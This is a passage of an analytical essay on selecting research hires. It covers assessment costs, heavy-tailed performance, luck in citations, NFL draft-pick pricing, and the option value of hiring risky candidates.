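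For a research group, the main cost is people's time. Suppose each hour of assessment uses an hour of a senior researcher's time, worth $150, and an hour of the applicant's, worth $50. One extra hour for each of 200 applicants then costs $40,000. The improvement from .19 to .42 has a corrected gain of $507,000, so the group could spend up to 12.7 extra hours on each applicant before the cost exceeded the gain. With an SDy of $41,600, the limit is 6.6 hours. A structured interview needs far less extra time than that, even with a second interviewer and careful scoring.

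The limit depends heavily on the value of a senior researcher's time, which may be well above their pay. If an hour away from research costs the group $500, the limit falls from 12.7 hours to 4.6.

An average like this can also justify too much assessment, because the later hours add less than the early ones. On the corrected figures, each .01 of validity is worth about $22,000, so an extra hour for everyone has to raise validity by nearly .02. Suppose each applicant can have several one-hour structured interviews, each with a validity of .42, and any two interviews correlate at .65. Averaging the ratings gives:

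| Interviews per applicant | Validity of the average | Value of the last interview | Cost of the last interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .46 | $93,000 | $40,000 |
| 3 | .48 | $38,000 | $40,000 |
| 4 | .49 | $21,000 | $40,000 |

The second interview is clearly worth holding, and the third roughly breaks even. If the interviews were less correlated, at .45, even a fourth would just about pay for itself. This is a reason to use the extra hour for something different, such as a research task, instead of another interview.

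Screening in stages changes the result more than any of these assumptions. If the group gave a second interview only to the 40 people who did best in the first, the second round would cost $8,000 instead of $40,000. The group would lose very little accuracy, because only about one in fifty of the people who would come in the top 5% after two interviews would have missed the top 40 after the first. At that price, a third interview is also worthwhile.

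Employers easily overlook the time applicants spend. If 200 people each spend twelve hours on a research problem, as Nanda asks, that is 2,400 hours in total, more than a year of full-time work for one person. At $50 an hour, that time is worth $120,000, and nearly all of it comes from people who won't get the job, though some of them will learn something useful. An employer that doesn't pay applicants for their time has little reason to keep the task short. Paying them, as Open Philanthropy does, makes the employer bear the cost of a long test.

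Long assessments can also reduce the gain directly, by driving applicants away. Giumetti (2011), in a dissertation on why applicants withdraw, notes that withdrawals can affect both the size and quality of the applicant pool. If a demanding process drove away half of the 200 applicants at random, z would fall from 2.06 to 1.76. With the structured interview, this would cost the group about $207,000 before corrections, more than a quarter of what it gained by switching. The loss would be greater if the strongest applicants left first, which is likely if they have the most other offers.

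## What changes if a few people produce most of the value?

The standard formula for the value of a hiring method assumes that each extra standard deviation of performance is worth the same amount. If one standard deviation is 48% of average output, the best of 200 applicants would produce about 2.3 times as much as the average one. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the best might produce ten times as much, and a few hires would produce most of an employer's results. Whether research output is heavy-tailed depends a good deal on which outputs are counted.

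### The dispute over the bell curve

In *The Best and the Rest* (2012), O'Boyle and Aguinis examined 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. For researchers, they counted articles in the top five journals of 54 fields between January 2000 and June 2009. A power law fitted the counts better than a bell curve in all 54 fields. In a power law, doubling the output always cuts the number of people who reach it by the same factor. They left out supervisors' ratings because training and instructions often push raters toward a bell curve.

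It was easy to find a distribution that fit these data better than a bell curve. The sample included only people with at least one article, and the average was 1.9 articles. A bell curve is symmetric, so it can't fit counts in which nobody is more than one article below the average and some people are far above it. The analysis also treated a student who wrote one paper and left research as comparable to a professor who published for the whole period.

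Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, argued that the way researchers measure performance often creates the extreme shapes. They proposed seven criteria for a fair measure, including that it should reflect people's behavior, cover everyone in the job, and compare similar jobs over a fixed period. In data from workplaces, laboratories, sports and computer simulations, a bell curve fitted better when the measures came closer to these criteria. Their main demonstration, as Marritt describes it in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, was to sample only from the upper tail of a bell curve. Most people in such a sample are just above the cut-off and a few are far above it. Professional athletes are a sample of this kind, and professional researchers are too, to some extent.

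These criteria partly settle the question by definition. Two researchers may behave much alike, yet one writes a paper that changes the field and the other writes one that nobody reads, and a research group cares about that difference. mathbabe's *if you redefine performance magical things happen* (2015) objects that O'Boyle and Aguinis switch between definitions of performance without explanation, and so apply findings about professional athletes to average workers. This is a fair criticism of their advice to managers, but less so of their data on researchers.

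Aguinis's group later moved away from the power law. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared seven distributions in 229 samples. A pure power law best described only 2% of the samples, a bell curve 5%, and a lognormal distribution (in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve) 6%. An exponential curve or a power law with an exponential cutoff best described 75%. Both have a long tail that thins out quickly at the very top, so there are stars, but few people are hundreds of times better than average.

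The 6% for the lognormal is probably too low. When the data couldn't separate two shapes, the tie went to the less flexible one, and the lognormal counts as flexible. In agriculture and computer science, for example, only this tie-breaking rule settled the result. The lognormal is still a reasonable model for an employer, because changing one number can make its tail nearly as thin as a bell curve's or very heavy.

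### How much the best people produce

Asking what share of the total the top 1% produce is more useful than asking whether a distribution counts as heavy-tailed. *How much does performance differ between people?* (Daniel and Todd, 2021) collects figures from many fields. The table shows some of these figures, with the first two rows corrected.

| What is counted | Share of the top 1% | Person at the 99th percentile, compared with the median |
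|---|---|---|
| Output in simple jobs, such as mail carrier | 1.5% | 1.4 times |
| Output in moderately complex jobs, such as cook | 1.9% | 1.7 times |
| Papers over a scientific career | 4.0% | 3.8 times |
| Citations over a scientific career | 7.2% | 7.5 times |
| Citations to papers in *Nature*, split among co-authors | 26% | 16 times |
| Founders' equity in start-ups backed by Y Combinator | over 80% | – |

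Daniel and Todd put the top 1%'s share of output at 3.0% and 3.7% for the first two rows, twice the values here. Those figures can't be right. By their own percentiles, even the best cook in 10,000 produces only 2.2 times as much as the median cook, so the top 1% can't average 3.7 times the mean. This error led them to conclude that ordinary jobs hardly differ from scientific publishing, where the top 1%'s share is 4.0%.

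The rows cover different groups of people, so comparisons between them are rough. The career figures, for example, come from physicists who published regularly for at least 20 years, which leaves out everyone who quit sooner.

Citations and sales also exaggerate differences in quality. Researchers tend to cite the best-known paper on a topic even if the next one is nearly as good. If a rival would have found the same result six months later, the first discovery moved the field ahead by only six months. The top researchers' share of the value is therefore probably smaller than their share of the citations, unless they choose problems that nobody else would have worked on.

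Research may have a heavier tail than cooking because publishing depends on many abilities multiplied together, as the physicist William Shockley suggested in 1957. These include thinking of a good problem, recognizing a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop. Someone 50% better than a colleague at each of eight such abilities would produce about 26 times as much, but someone 10% better at each would produce only about twice as much, so multiplication alone doesn't guarantee very large differences in output. Shockley called the idea speculation, and a recent meta-analysis of ordinary jobs found that adding people's traits together explains performance better than multiplying them.

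### Results include luck

All of these figures describe results after the fact. An employer needs to know how much applicants' expected results differ, and those differences are always smaller. Lottery winnings, for example, are extremely heavy-tailed, and the number of tickets someone buys predicts how much they win. But if everyone buys between one and ten tickets, the best prospect has at most ten times the expected winnings of the worst. Daniel and Todd use this kind of example to show that outcomes can be heavy-tailed and a predictor valid without the predictions being heavy-tailed.

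In science, we can partly separate luck from ability. A 2016 model by Sinatra and co-authors, described by Daniel and Todd, treats a paper's citations as the scientist's ability factor, which stays the same for a whole career, multiplied by luck, which varies from paper to paper. A physicist at the 99th percentile has an ability factor 2.9 times the median, while a paper at the 99th percentile of luck gets 9.4 times as many citations as one with median luck. For a single paper, ability accounts for just under a fifth of the variation in the logarithm of citations. Luck averages out over a career, but an employer that judges a young researcher by one paper is judging mostly luck.

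The ability factor helps predict who will succeed. Estimates of it from a scientist's early papers predicted Nobel prizes better than total citations did, while the number of papers predicted them barely better than chance. But these estimates use citations ten years after publication, so someone's first six years of work can't be judged this way until 16 years into their career. Predictions based on the estimates can also be far off. When Sinatra's team used scientists' first 20 papers to predict a standard citation index, the prediction was off by more than two standard deviations for about 40% of those who went on to write more than 70 papers.

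Experts can sometimes foresee success without a long track record to go on. Inventors can pay a Canadian program to assess an invention, and many go ahead even after a bad assessment, which largely avoids the problem of range restriction. Among the highest-rated inventions, 55% succeeded commercially, compared with none of the lowest-rated. This shows that the assessors could recognize hopeless ideas, but not that they could tell a modest success from a huge one.

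### What accuracy is worth when performance is lognormal

Suppose performance is lognormal. Let s be the standard deviation of the logarithm of performance, and r the correlation of that logarithm with the selection score. For a candidate who scores x standard deviations above average, the best guess of log performance is srx above average, with a remaining spread of s√(1 − r²). The mean of a lognormal distribution is exp(m + v²/2), where m is the mean of the logarithm and v its spread. Dividing the candidate's expected performance by the average for all applicants gives

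exp(srx − s²r²/2)

The table applies this to a candidate two standard deviations above average and compares it with a bell curve.

| Shape of performance | Share of the top 1% | Expected performance if r = .3 | If r = .5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 48% of the mean | 2.3% | 1.3 times the mean | 1.5 |
| Lognormal, s = 1 | 9% | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Lognormal, s = 1.5 | 20% | 2.2 | 3.4 |

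For comparison, the career citations in the earlier table correspond to an s of about .87, and the career papers to about .57.

Better selection is worth much more if performance is heavy-tailed. Suppose the group hiring ten of 200 applicants switches from an unstructured interview (.19) to a structured one (.42). The ten hires' combined output rises by the output of 2.3 average researchers under the bell curve, 7.5 with s = 1, and about 14 with s = 1.5. Daniel and Todd argue that an employer unsure about the shape should move its estimate part of the way toward the heavy-tailed one. If the group thinks the bell curve and s = 1 are equally likely, it should expect a gain equal to the output of about 4.9 average researchers.

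Many high scorers will produce much less than these averages, which a few very productive people pull up. With s = 1 and r = .42, a candidate who scores two standard deviations above average on the test has an expected output of 2.1 times the mean, but about a 35% chance of producing less than the mean. The 1% of candidates with the highest test scores would account for only 2.8% of total output, compared with 9% for the 1% who turn out to be most productive.

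This formula gives the wrong answer if s comes from a measure strongly affected by luck and r from a steadier one. Luck widens the spread of results, which raises s, and weakens the link between test scores and results, which lowers r. If luck is unrelated to the test and both numbers come from the same measure, the two effects cancel exactly, because only the product of s and r matters. For citations to a single paper by Sinatra's physicists, s is about 1.07, but the ability factor has a spread of only .46. If a test correlates .42 with the logarithm of ability, a candidate two standard deviations above average on the test should get 1.4 times the average number of citations. Combining .42 with 1.07 would wrongly give 2.2 times the average.

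Supervisors' ratings on a scale from 1 to 10 also can't show that one person is fifty times as productive as another. Using the .42 for structured interviews in this model assumes that each extra rating point stands for roughly the same percentage increase in output, and nobody has shown that it does.

### Estimates from real output data

Joo, Aguinis and colleagues (2022), in *HRM's financial value from obtaining more star performers*, estimated the difference stars make in money terms. They applied the standard formula to 206 samples with 824,924 workers, once with SDy at 40% of salary and once with SDy based on the full spread of people's output. Using the full spread made the estimated value of selection about nine times as large on average, and about 12 times as large for researchers. Including three extreme samples that were left out of the average of nine raises it to 29, which shows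 how unstable averages of heavy-tailed data can be.

Much of the ninefold difference comes from how Joo and colleagues converted output into dollars, not from stars. They started from an older study in which supervisors' percentile estimates gave an SDy 2.75 times as large as the 40% rule did, and that ratio is built into all their results. Compared with a percentile method that ignores the top 15% of workers, using the full spread of output multiplies the value by 2.8 on average and by 4.1 for researchers.

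Even 4.1 may be too high. The percentile method averages the gaps from the 85th percentile to the median, from the median to the 15th percentile, and from the 15th percentile to the minimum. Most of the samples of researchers use publication counts. In a field where most authors have a single article, the two lower gaps are zero, so the percentile estimate is very small and the full spread looks very large by comparison.

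Joo and colleagues also assumed validities of .30 to .50, whatever the shape of the distribution, and did not observe any employer selecting star performers. Validities are typically measured against performance ratings, and combining them with the full spread of output can overstate the gain from selection. In the lognormal model, for an employer that hires the top 5% with a validity of .42 for log performance, this shortcut is nearly right when s = 1 but gives about twice the true gain when s = 2. Their data are good evidence that a fixed 40% of salary is too low for jobs with a few very productive people, but poor evidence for any particular multiple.

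### Why the top scorer is seldom the best performer

If a few people matter so much, an employer might want to find the very best rather than raise the average. Tests are bad at this. When scores and performance are jointly normal, the chance that someone exactly at the 99th percentile of the test is among the top 1% of performers is

1 − Φ(2.33 × √((1 − r) / (1 + r)))

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value, and 2.33 is the 99th percentile in standard deviations. The chance is 3% at r = .20, 7% at .42, 12% at .60 and 22% at .80. A useless test would give 1%, so a good structured interview improves the odds sevenfold and is still wrong 93% of the time. The result is the same for lognormal performance, as long as r is the correlation with its logarithm, because taking logarithms doesn't change anyone's rank.

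The best performer usually has a good test score and is also very strong in something the test didn't measure. Of 200 applicants, two score in the top 1% and another 38 in the rest of the top fifth. Each of those 38 is less likely to be the best performer than either of the top two, but as a group they are more likely to include that person. If the test's validity is .42, the best performer of the 200 can be expected to score 1.15 standard deviations above the mean, which would rank about 25th.

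An employer that wants to find this person therefore needs a long shortlist. The table gives the approximate chance that the shortlist includes the best performer among 200 applicants.

| Length of shortlist | r = .20 | r = .42 | r = .60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% | 12% |
| 10 | 13% | 30% | 50% |
| 20 | 23% | 45% | 67% |
| 40 | 38% | 63% | 83% |
| 60 | 51% | 75% | 91% |

A shortlist of 40 after one structured interview almost always includes the candidate who would rank first after a second. But it leaves out the best performer more than a third of the time, because interview scores tend to correlate more strongly with each other than with later work. If the group expects performance to be heavy-tailed, it should cut fewer candidates at the first stage and use different evidence at the next, such as a research task. With s = 1, the best of 200 produces about ten times the average,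 compared with 2.3 times under the bell curve, so missing that person means losing far more output.

A longer shortlist helps only if a later stage can identify the best person on it. Going from 40 candidates to 60 raises the chance of including that person by 12 percentage points, but raises the chance of hiring them by less. It also adds 20 people to assess, so the money may be better spent on a more accurate first stage. Raising that stage's validity from .42 to .60 would make a list of 20 slightly better than a list of 40 is now.

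### Whether predictors still work at the top

All of this assumes that a test works as well among outstanding people as among average ones. Validities measured on ordinary staff can't show whether this is true, partly because supervisors give the same top rating to very good and extraordinary people. A test might separate weak researchers from competent ones without identifying the outstanding ones.

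The best evidence against such a plateau comes from mathematics. Agarwal and Gaulé followed contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a high school competition with a maximum score of 42. According to Daniel and Todd, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.5% more citations in mathematics later on. Compounded over ten points, that is about 55% more citations. The relationship held across the whole range of scores, although everyone in the sample was exceptional. It was almost as strong among people who took their PhDs at the same university, so better training at famous departments is unlikely to explain most of it.

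Among 1,586 people who scored in the top 1% on a mathematics test at age 13, those with higher scores were more likely to have a patent or scientific publication as adults. This held even among people with the same highest degree. In the US grants data, too, reviewers' scores tracked citations more closely among the best-scored grants.

These results suggest that hard tests keep some validity among the most able people. But these tests were difficult enough to separate exceptional people, and many hiring tests aren't. If thirty applicants get full marks on a coding test, it can't help the group choose among them. The Olympiad results also concern teenagers who went on to do the same kind of work, and nothing similar exists for research tasks in AI safety.

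### When an extreme score is a warning

So far a higher score has always been a better sign, but it may not be if the errors in the scores are themselves heavy-tailed. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) gives a simple model in which half of a population has high skill, worth 1, and half has low skill, worth 0. Each score is skill plus an error. A higher score always makes high skill more likely if the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but not always if they follow a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which has a very long tail.

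| Score | Chance of high skill, bell-curve errors | Chance of high skill, long-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 67% |
| 2 | 82% | 71% |
| 3 | 92% | 67% |
| 5 | 99% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 55% |

If errors are long-tailed, a score of 10 is almost certainly the result of a huge error. Huge errors happen to skilled and unskilled people nearly equally often, so the score is weak evidence of skill, and an employer should prefer the candidate who scored 2.

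Mixing good and bad measurements can have the same effect, as Denrell and Liu showed in 2012. Suppose a careful grader marks half of the candidates, with errors half as large as the spread in ability, and a careless one marks the rest, with errors three times as large as that spread. If nobody records who marked each candidate, those who score 2 have an average ability of .78, while those who score 4 average only .43, because nearly every score of 4 comes from the careless grader. An employer that records the grader can avoid this problem by pulling the careless grader's scores much further toward the average before comparing candidates.

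A research task marked out of 20 can't produce errors as large as those in the first model, because the scale has a maximum. Citation counts and download figures have no maximum, so an employer that uses them should take logarithms or convert them to ranks. Cheating can still distort the top of a bounded scale, as the high scores of the applicants MATS flagged for misusing AI tools suggest.

Repeating the selection doesn't help if the same luck counts every time. Denrell and colleagues simulated 50 firms, replacing the worst-performing tenth each period. When each firm kept its initial luck for life, the share of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back toward half, because only firms with extreme luck survived many rounds. When luck was new each period, the share kept rising. In hiring, one famous paper can impress the application screener, the interviewer and the committee. The group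 should hide the candidate's publication record from whoever grades the research task, so that the task provides fresh evidence.

Citations seem to be a more reliable guide to merit in practice than in the model. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) tested the prediction that the most-cited papers have lower expected merit and found that top performance still went with the highest merit. The dip in expected merit came in the middle range, where early luck could lift mediocre work to a high level but not to the top. Sinatra's model also implies that more citations are always better evidence of merit, because luck in that model follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

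One success is still weak evidence of ability. In that model, a single paper with ten times the typical number of citations suggests an ability factor about 1.5 times the typical one. Ten papers, each with three times the typical number of citations, together suggest a factor of about 2.1. An employer should therefore prefer the researcher with the ten papers, even if none of them is well known.

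## How good are sports teams at picking future stars?

Every year, teams in the National Football League (NFL), the top league in American football, rank their candidates in public and visibly give something up to get one ahead of another, which few employers do. They also know their candidates unusually well, because scouts have watched them play the same game in college for several years. Other teams hire most of the players that a team passes over, so researchers can follow nearly the whole group instead of just one employer's hires.

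### How the draft works

Teams hire new players in an annual draft, taking turns to choose them, mostly from university teams. In each of the seven rounds, the team with the worst record in the previous season chooses first and the champion chooses last. There are 32 teams, so the first round is picks 1 to 32. A player can sign only with the team that picked them, usually for about four years.

A salary cap limits each team's total spending on players ($128 million in 2009), so overpaying one player leaves less for the others. League rules also largely determine new players' pay, which falls steeply from the first pick onward.

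Teams can trade picks. A team that badly wants a certain player may give up two later picks for one earlier pick. This is called trading up, and the other team is trading down.

### What an early pick costs

Massey and Thaler (2013), in *The Loser's Curse*, used 407 trades from 1983 to 2008 to estimate what teams pay for each pick. As a share of the price of the first pick, the price of pick number t is about

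exp(−0.0996 × (t − 1)^0.745)

By this formula, the first pick trades for the 14th and 15th together. The formula fits the trades closely, partly because teams bargain from the same chart of trade values. Mike McCoy, an engineer who was then a part-owner of the Dallas Cowboys, drew up the chart in 1991 to describe past trades and did not try to estimate what the picks were worth.

The table compares these prices with players' pay on a recent scale, as Shaffer and Shaffer report it.

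| Pick | Price in trades, 1983–2008 | Pay over four years, recent scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% ($48.8 million) |
| 10 | 60% | 55% |
| 20 | 41% | 37% |
| 30 | 29% | 31% |

A team that uses an early pick therefore pays twice, once in the later picks it could have had instead and again in salary.

To find out whether early picks are worth it, Massey and Thaler estimated the dollar value of performance from the pay of experienced players, who can negotiate with any team. A season as a backup was worth about $0.9 million, a season as a regular starter $4.8 million, and a season that earned a place in the Pro Bowl, the league's all-star game, $8.2 million. They valued each new player's first five seasons this way and subtracted the player's pay. The difference is the surplus, which a team can spend on other players.

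The first player picked performs best on average, but also costs the most and has the smallest expected surplus in the first round. Surplus rises through the round and peaks near the start of the second. It averages $1.02 million a season for first-round players and $1.17 million for second-round players. Teams still give up about four times as much in trades for the first pick overall as for the first pick of the second round.

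These dollar values depend on a model of pay, so Massey and Thaler also ran a test that didn't need them. They compared each first-round player with pairs of later players whose two picks together had the same or slightly lower trade value. Across 8,526 such trades, the two later players together started 5.4 more games a season than the first-round player. The better of the two alone started 0.83 more games a season and was chosen for the Pro Bowl as often, for about half the pay. This last comparison uses hindsight, since a real team has to pay and train both players until it learns which is better.

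### Telling two similar players apart

Massey and Thaler found that the earlier of two consecutive picks at the same position turns out to be the better player 52% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. An ESPN article, *The argument against trading up in the draft*, gives 53% for the whole draft and 58% for the first round.

The 52% doesn't prove that scouts know almost nothing, because a fairly good predictor would produce the same result. Half of these pairs are seven picks apart or less, so the teams thought the two players were similar. Suppose teams ranked 250 players with a validity of .42, the estimate for structured interviews. If scores and performance are normally distributed, two players seven places apart would differ by only .13 standard deviations in score on average, and the higher-ranked one would be better about 52% of the time.

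How much teams give up for an earlier pick is harder to defend. By the formula, the 10th pick is worth 31% more than the 17th. Massey and Thaler found that the 221 players acquired by trading up did no better than others picked at the same point, which suggests that the teams had no special knowledge of the players they wanted.

More recent data also suggest that teams can sort players into broad groups but not rank them finely. Shaffer and Shaffer studied 2,544 players drafted from 2011 to 2020, using analysts' grades for each play. Players from earlier rounds generally had better grades, except that the fourth and fifth rounds were alike. Within rounds, the study found no difference between the top, middle and bottom thirds. The last twelve picks of the first round had an average grade of 63.8, and the first twelve of the second had 64.4. The abstract reports no correlation between performance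 and the value teams put on picks, but that result compares only the changes from one pick to the next, where luck outweighs any real difference.

### Paying for stars or overconfidence?

Massey and Thaler think teams give up so much for high draft picks mainly because they are overconfident. People tend to make forecasts more extreme than their evidence justifies, and the team that trades up for a player is likely to be the one that overrated him most. The statisticians Ryan Brill and Abraham Wyner reply that teams may be rational if they care more about the chance of getting a star than about a pick's average value. A team might need one or two exceptional players to win a championship, and such players are rarely available later.

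An invented example shows when this argument holds. Suppose a team can keep an early pick with a surplus of $1.0 million a season or trade it for two later picks with a total surplus of $2.2 million. The early pick has a 10% chance of becoming a star, and each later pick has a 2% chance. Keeping the early pick gives the team 0.06 more stars on average, at a cost of $1.2 million a season. That makes sense if a star is worth at least $20 million a season more to the team than the market price. But if each later pick had a 5% chance, the two would produce as many stars on average as the early pick, and the team could not justify keeping it by valuing stars more highly.

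For Pro Bowl players, the data look like the second case, since trading down gave up no Pro Bowl seasons on average. Brill and Wyner's argument therefore has to be about players rarer than Pro Bowlers. Massey and Thaler tried doubling the value of the seven or so best players in the league each season, and surplus still rose through the first round. They also point out that a football team has 22 regular starters, which limits how much one player can matter. These are good answers, but they can't rule out that a few players are worth many times the market price. There are also too few such players to estimate precisely how their numbers fall from one pick to the next.

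Scouts' forecasts could help separate the two explanations. A team that knowingly gambles on a small chance of getting a star should give realistic odds, whereas an overconfident team will predict too many stars. Massey and Thaler mention that scouts predicted exceptional performance too often, and that among the players they expected to be superstars, higher-rated players didn't perform better. This is the most direct evidence of overconfidence, but they report it only in a footnote, without the figures.

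If some teams were better at spotting stars, they should get more from their draft picks than other teams year after year. Paine reports in *NFL Teams Still Can't Beat the Draft* that earlier picks generally have better careers, but that teams that beat the average for their picks tend not to do so again. A team that trades up because it trusts its own scouts more than everyone else's is therefore probably making a mistake.

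A third test is whether the prices of picks change when players' pay does. A 2011 agreement cut the pay of the earliest picks. According to PFF, a football statistics company, the first pick of 2010 signed for $78 million over five years and the first pick of 2011 for $22 million over four. This should have made early picks more valuable compared with later ones, but teams kept using the old price list. Open Source Football (2023) found that late first-round picks still had a higher surplus than early ones. Since prices hardly responded to such a large change, teams seem to set them more by habit than by calculation, unless a star is worth so much that pay barely matters.

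A desire for stars explains teams' impatience even less well. Teams customarily trade a third-round pick this year for a second-round pick next year. Massey and Thaler calculate that such trades imply an interest rate of 136% a year. A manager who expects to be fired after another bad season might accept that rate, even though it is bad for the team.

Teams that made better trades by Massey and Thaler's measure also won more games. In the last four years of their data, a team one standard deviation better at trading won about 1.5 more games per 16-game season, although well-run teams probably do other things right too. If teams trade up for stars in order to win championships, a better test would be whether teams that trade up win more championships. Overconfidence and habit probably explain part of the price of early picks, but nobody has shown how much.

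### College records and physical tests

Before the draft, the NFL invites players to the Combine, where they sprint, jump, and take a short cognitive test called the Wonderlic. *On the predictive efficiency of past performance and physical ability* (Lyons et al., 2011) found that college performance predicted NFL performance better than a variety of these physical tests did. College performance, unlike the physical tests, remained a valid predictor for four years, though its validity declined over time. Live Science's *Why NFL Draft Picks Often Fail* describes a study of quarterbacks, running backs and wide receivers in which neither the physical tests nor the Wonderlic predicted success, except for sprint times among running backs.

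This supports Wernimont and Campbell's advice to look first at samples of past work. However, everyone in these studies had already passed years of selection for speed and strength, so range restriction could hide much of speed's contribution.

The evidence on quarterbacks, who direct the attack and throw the ball, is more disputed. *Catching a draft* (Berri and Simmons, 2011) found only a weak correlation between how early quarterbacks were picked and how well they later played. Many of the qualities that led teams to pick a quarterback early were unrelated to later performance. Berri went further in an interview with The Ringer (2022), saying that draft position and performance per play are not related among quarterbacks who get a chance to play.

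The blog post *Are early NFL draft picks no better than late draft picks?* (2012) objects that this leaves out quarterbacks whom coaches judged too weak to play. It compares picks to lottery tickets. If early tickets have a 20% chance of winning $10 and late ones a 5% chance, the early tickets are four times as valuable, but anyone who looks only at winning tickets will think they are equal. A reader replied that some difference should remain even among those who play, and found one in baseball, where top-ten picks who reached the major leagues hit better than later picks who did.

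*The Quarterback Prediction Problem* (2011) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Berri and Simmons. It found that teams combine the available information, including scouts' impressions, quite effectively, and that their mistakes come from unforeseeable luck later on. One of its two measures of success was games played, which favors early picks because coaches give them more chances. But performance per play counts only quarterbacks who did well enough to stay on the field. The truth is probably somewhere between the two conclusions.

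Teams also seem to give too much weight to where someone played. According to *Predicting the National Football League* (2021), a 2015 study by Kitchens found that players from highly ranked college teams are drafted earlier than others of the same ability. Research employers may make the same mistake with candidates from famous universities.

### Staying with a high pick

Once a team has used an early pick on a player, it may find it hard to admit a mistake. In 1995 Barry Staw and Ha Hoang reported that professional basketball teams gave early picks more playing time, and kept them longer, than their performance justified. Staw and Hoang saw this as a sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with something because of what they have already put into it. Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber retested this in 1999, allowing for other explanations, and found a similar but weaker effect.

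It is reasonable for teams to show some patience with an early pick who has played badly, because one bad season doesn't cancel years of good evidence from college. He may still be a better prospect than a late pick with the same record. To separate this from a sunk-cost effect, we can check whether draft position still predicts future performance among players with equal records so far. If it predicts only playing time, coaches are giving it too much weight.

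In football, Massey and Thaler found that more than five years after the draft, early picks were still paid slightly more than other players with similar records. They suggest that teams may be slow to change their minds, or that the records leave out something teams can see. A research group can also be slow to change its mind about a new researcher it worked hard to recruit, which is another reason for the first year's work to be reviewed by someone who had no part in the hiring.

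### What carries over to research hiring

Early draft picks have a low surplus because teams pay them much higher salaries and give up more picks to get them. A research group with a fixed pay scale usually pays its first and fifth choices about the same, so its first choice is still the best value.

The lesson applies when the top candidate is harder to hire, for example because they want a higher salary or can't start for a year. Suppose a group ranks 200 applicants by a structured interview with a validity of .42, and a standard deviation of performance is worth $80,000 a year. The top scorer will typically be about .33 standard deviations ahead of the second in interview score, but only .14 ahead in expected performance, which is worth about $11,000 a year. If performance is lognormal with s = 1, the top scorer's expected output is about 15% higher than the second's. Neither advantage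 is large enough to justify giving up a second post to hire the top scorer.

It may be worth giving up more for a star in research than in football. A football team can field only eleven players at once, and each can affect only that team's games, whereas any number of people can use a good research result. So the finding that teams lose no Pro Bowl seasons by trading down may not apply to research, where one person can produce ten times the average.

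Research employers also get much worse feedback. A football team can measure performance every week and see within a few seasons how the players it passed over have done. If teams still overvalue small differences between players after decades of such feedback, a research group that waits years for ambiguous results is unlikely to judge its own accuracy well. Before making offers, it could at least write down how likely it thinks each finalist is to do outstanding work, then check those estimates against what all the finalists later produced.

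## When is it worth hiring a risky candidate?

In *Hiring Risky Workers* (1998), the economist Edward Lazear argued that an employer choosing between two candidates with the same expected output should prefer the one whose output is harder to predict, and may even pay that person more. This is because the employer can dismiss a worker who disappoints and keep one who does well. A football team, for example, loses a season or two on a disappointing draft pick but can benefit from a star for years. Similarly, a financial option to buy a share at a fixed price is worth more when the share price is volatile, because the owner doesn't have to use it if the price falls.

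### Working out the value of uncertainty

Suppose a safe candidate would produce 100 units of value a year for four years. A risky candidate would produce either 60 or 140 a year, with equal chances. The employer finds out which after one year and replaces a poor performer with a safe hire.

| | Year 1 | Years 2–4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe hire | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Risky hire who does well | 140 | 420 | 560 |
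| Risky hire who does badly, then a safe hire | 60 | 300 | 360 |
| Average for the risky hire | 100 | 360 | 460 |

The risky hire is worth 60 more than the safe one on average, although half of the time the employer ends up worse off. The employer has to dismiss half of its risky hires, so the advantage disappears if each dismissal costs 120. If dismissal is free, the employer could accept a risky candidate who is worse on average, with an expected output as low as 76 a year (either 36 or 116).

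The employer also has to learn quickly how good the person is. If this takes two years, the expected total falls from 460 to 440, and if it takes three, to 420. Mistakes also lower the total. If the employer judges people correctly only three quarters of the time after one year, it keeps some poor performers and loses some good ones, and the total is 430. Staff at Open Philanthropy took about two months just to feel confident about their trialists.

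The last condition Lazear requires is that the first employer have some advantage over rivals, such as private information or the cost to workers of moving. Without one, if everyone can see that the new hire produces 140 and would do so anywhere, other employers will offer higher pay until the first one has nothing left to gain. Part of the risk must also be specific to that employer. For example, a researcher who gets on unusually well with one group's mentors might produce 140 there but only 120 elsewhere. The group would have to raise the researcher's pay by up to 20 a year to keep them, which leaves it an expected total of 430.

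### How much uncertainty should count

No real candidate is as safe as the one in the example. After a structured interview with a validity of .42, the uncertainty about a candidate's performance is still 91% of the spread among all applicants, by the formula √(1 − r²). Suppose the group has worked with another candidate for years and can judge them with a validity of .80, which reduces the uncertainty to 60%. Suppose also that the group learns each person's true performance after a year, and can replace anyone who performs worse than it had expected the familiar candidate to perform.

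If performance is normally distributed, the two candidates are then equally good choices over four years when the stranger's expected performance is about .15 standard deviations lower. If a standard deviation is worth $80,000 a year, that difference is worth $12,000 a year. Uncertainty can be a reason to choose the riskier of two similar candidates, but it can't make up for a clear difference in expected performance, even if dismissal is free and the employer knows after a year exactly how well the person performs.

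The option is worth more if a few people produce most of the value. Suppose a risky candidate has a 10% chance of producing 500 a year and otherwise produces about 56, so the average is still 100. The expected total over four years is 520, and the gain is twice as large as in the first example. But the employer has to dismiss nine in ten of these hires, so the gain disappears if each dismissal costs 133, only slightly more than the break-even cost in the first example.

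### Why employers try out too few newcomers

Terviö (2009), in *Superstars and Mediocrities*, examined an industry in which people's talent is revealed only when they work, and is then visible to everyone. As Pallais described, an employer that tries a newcomer pays for information that mostly benefits the worker. Employers therefore try too few newcomers and bid too much for experienced people, so many mediocre workers keep their jobs.

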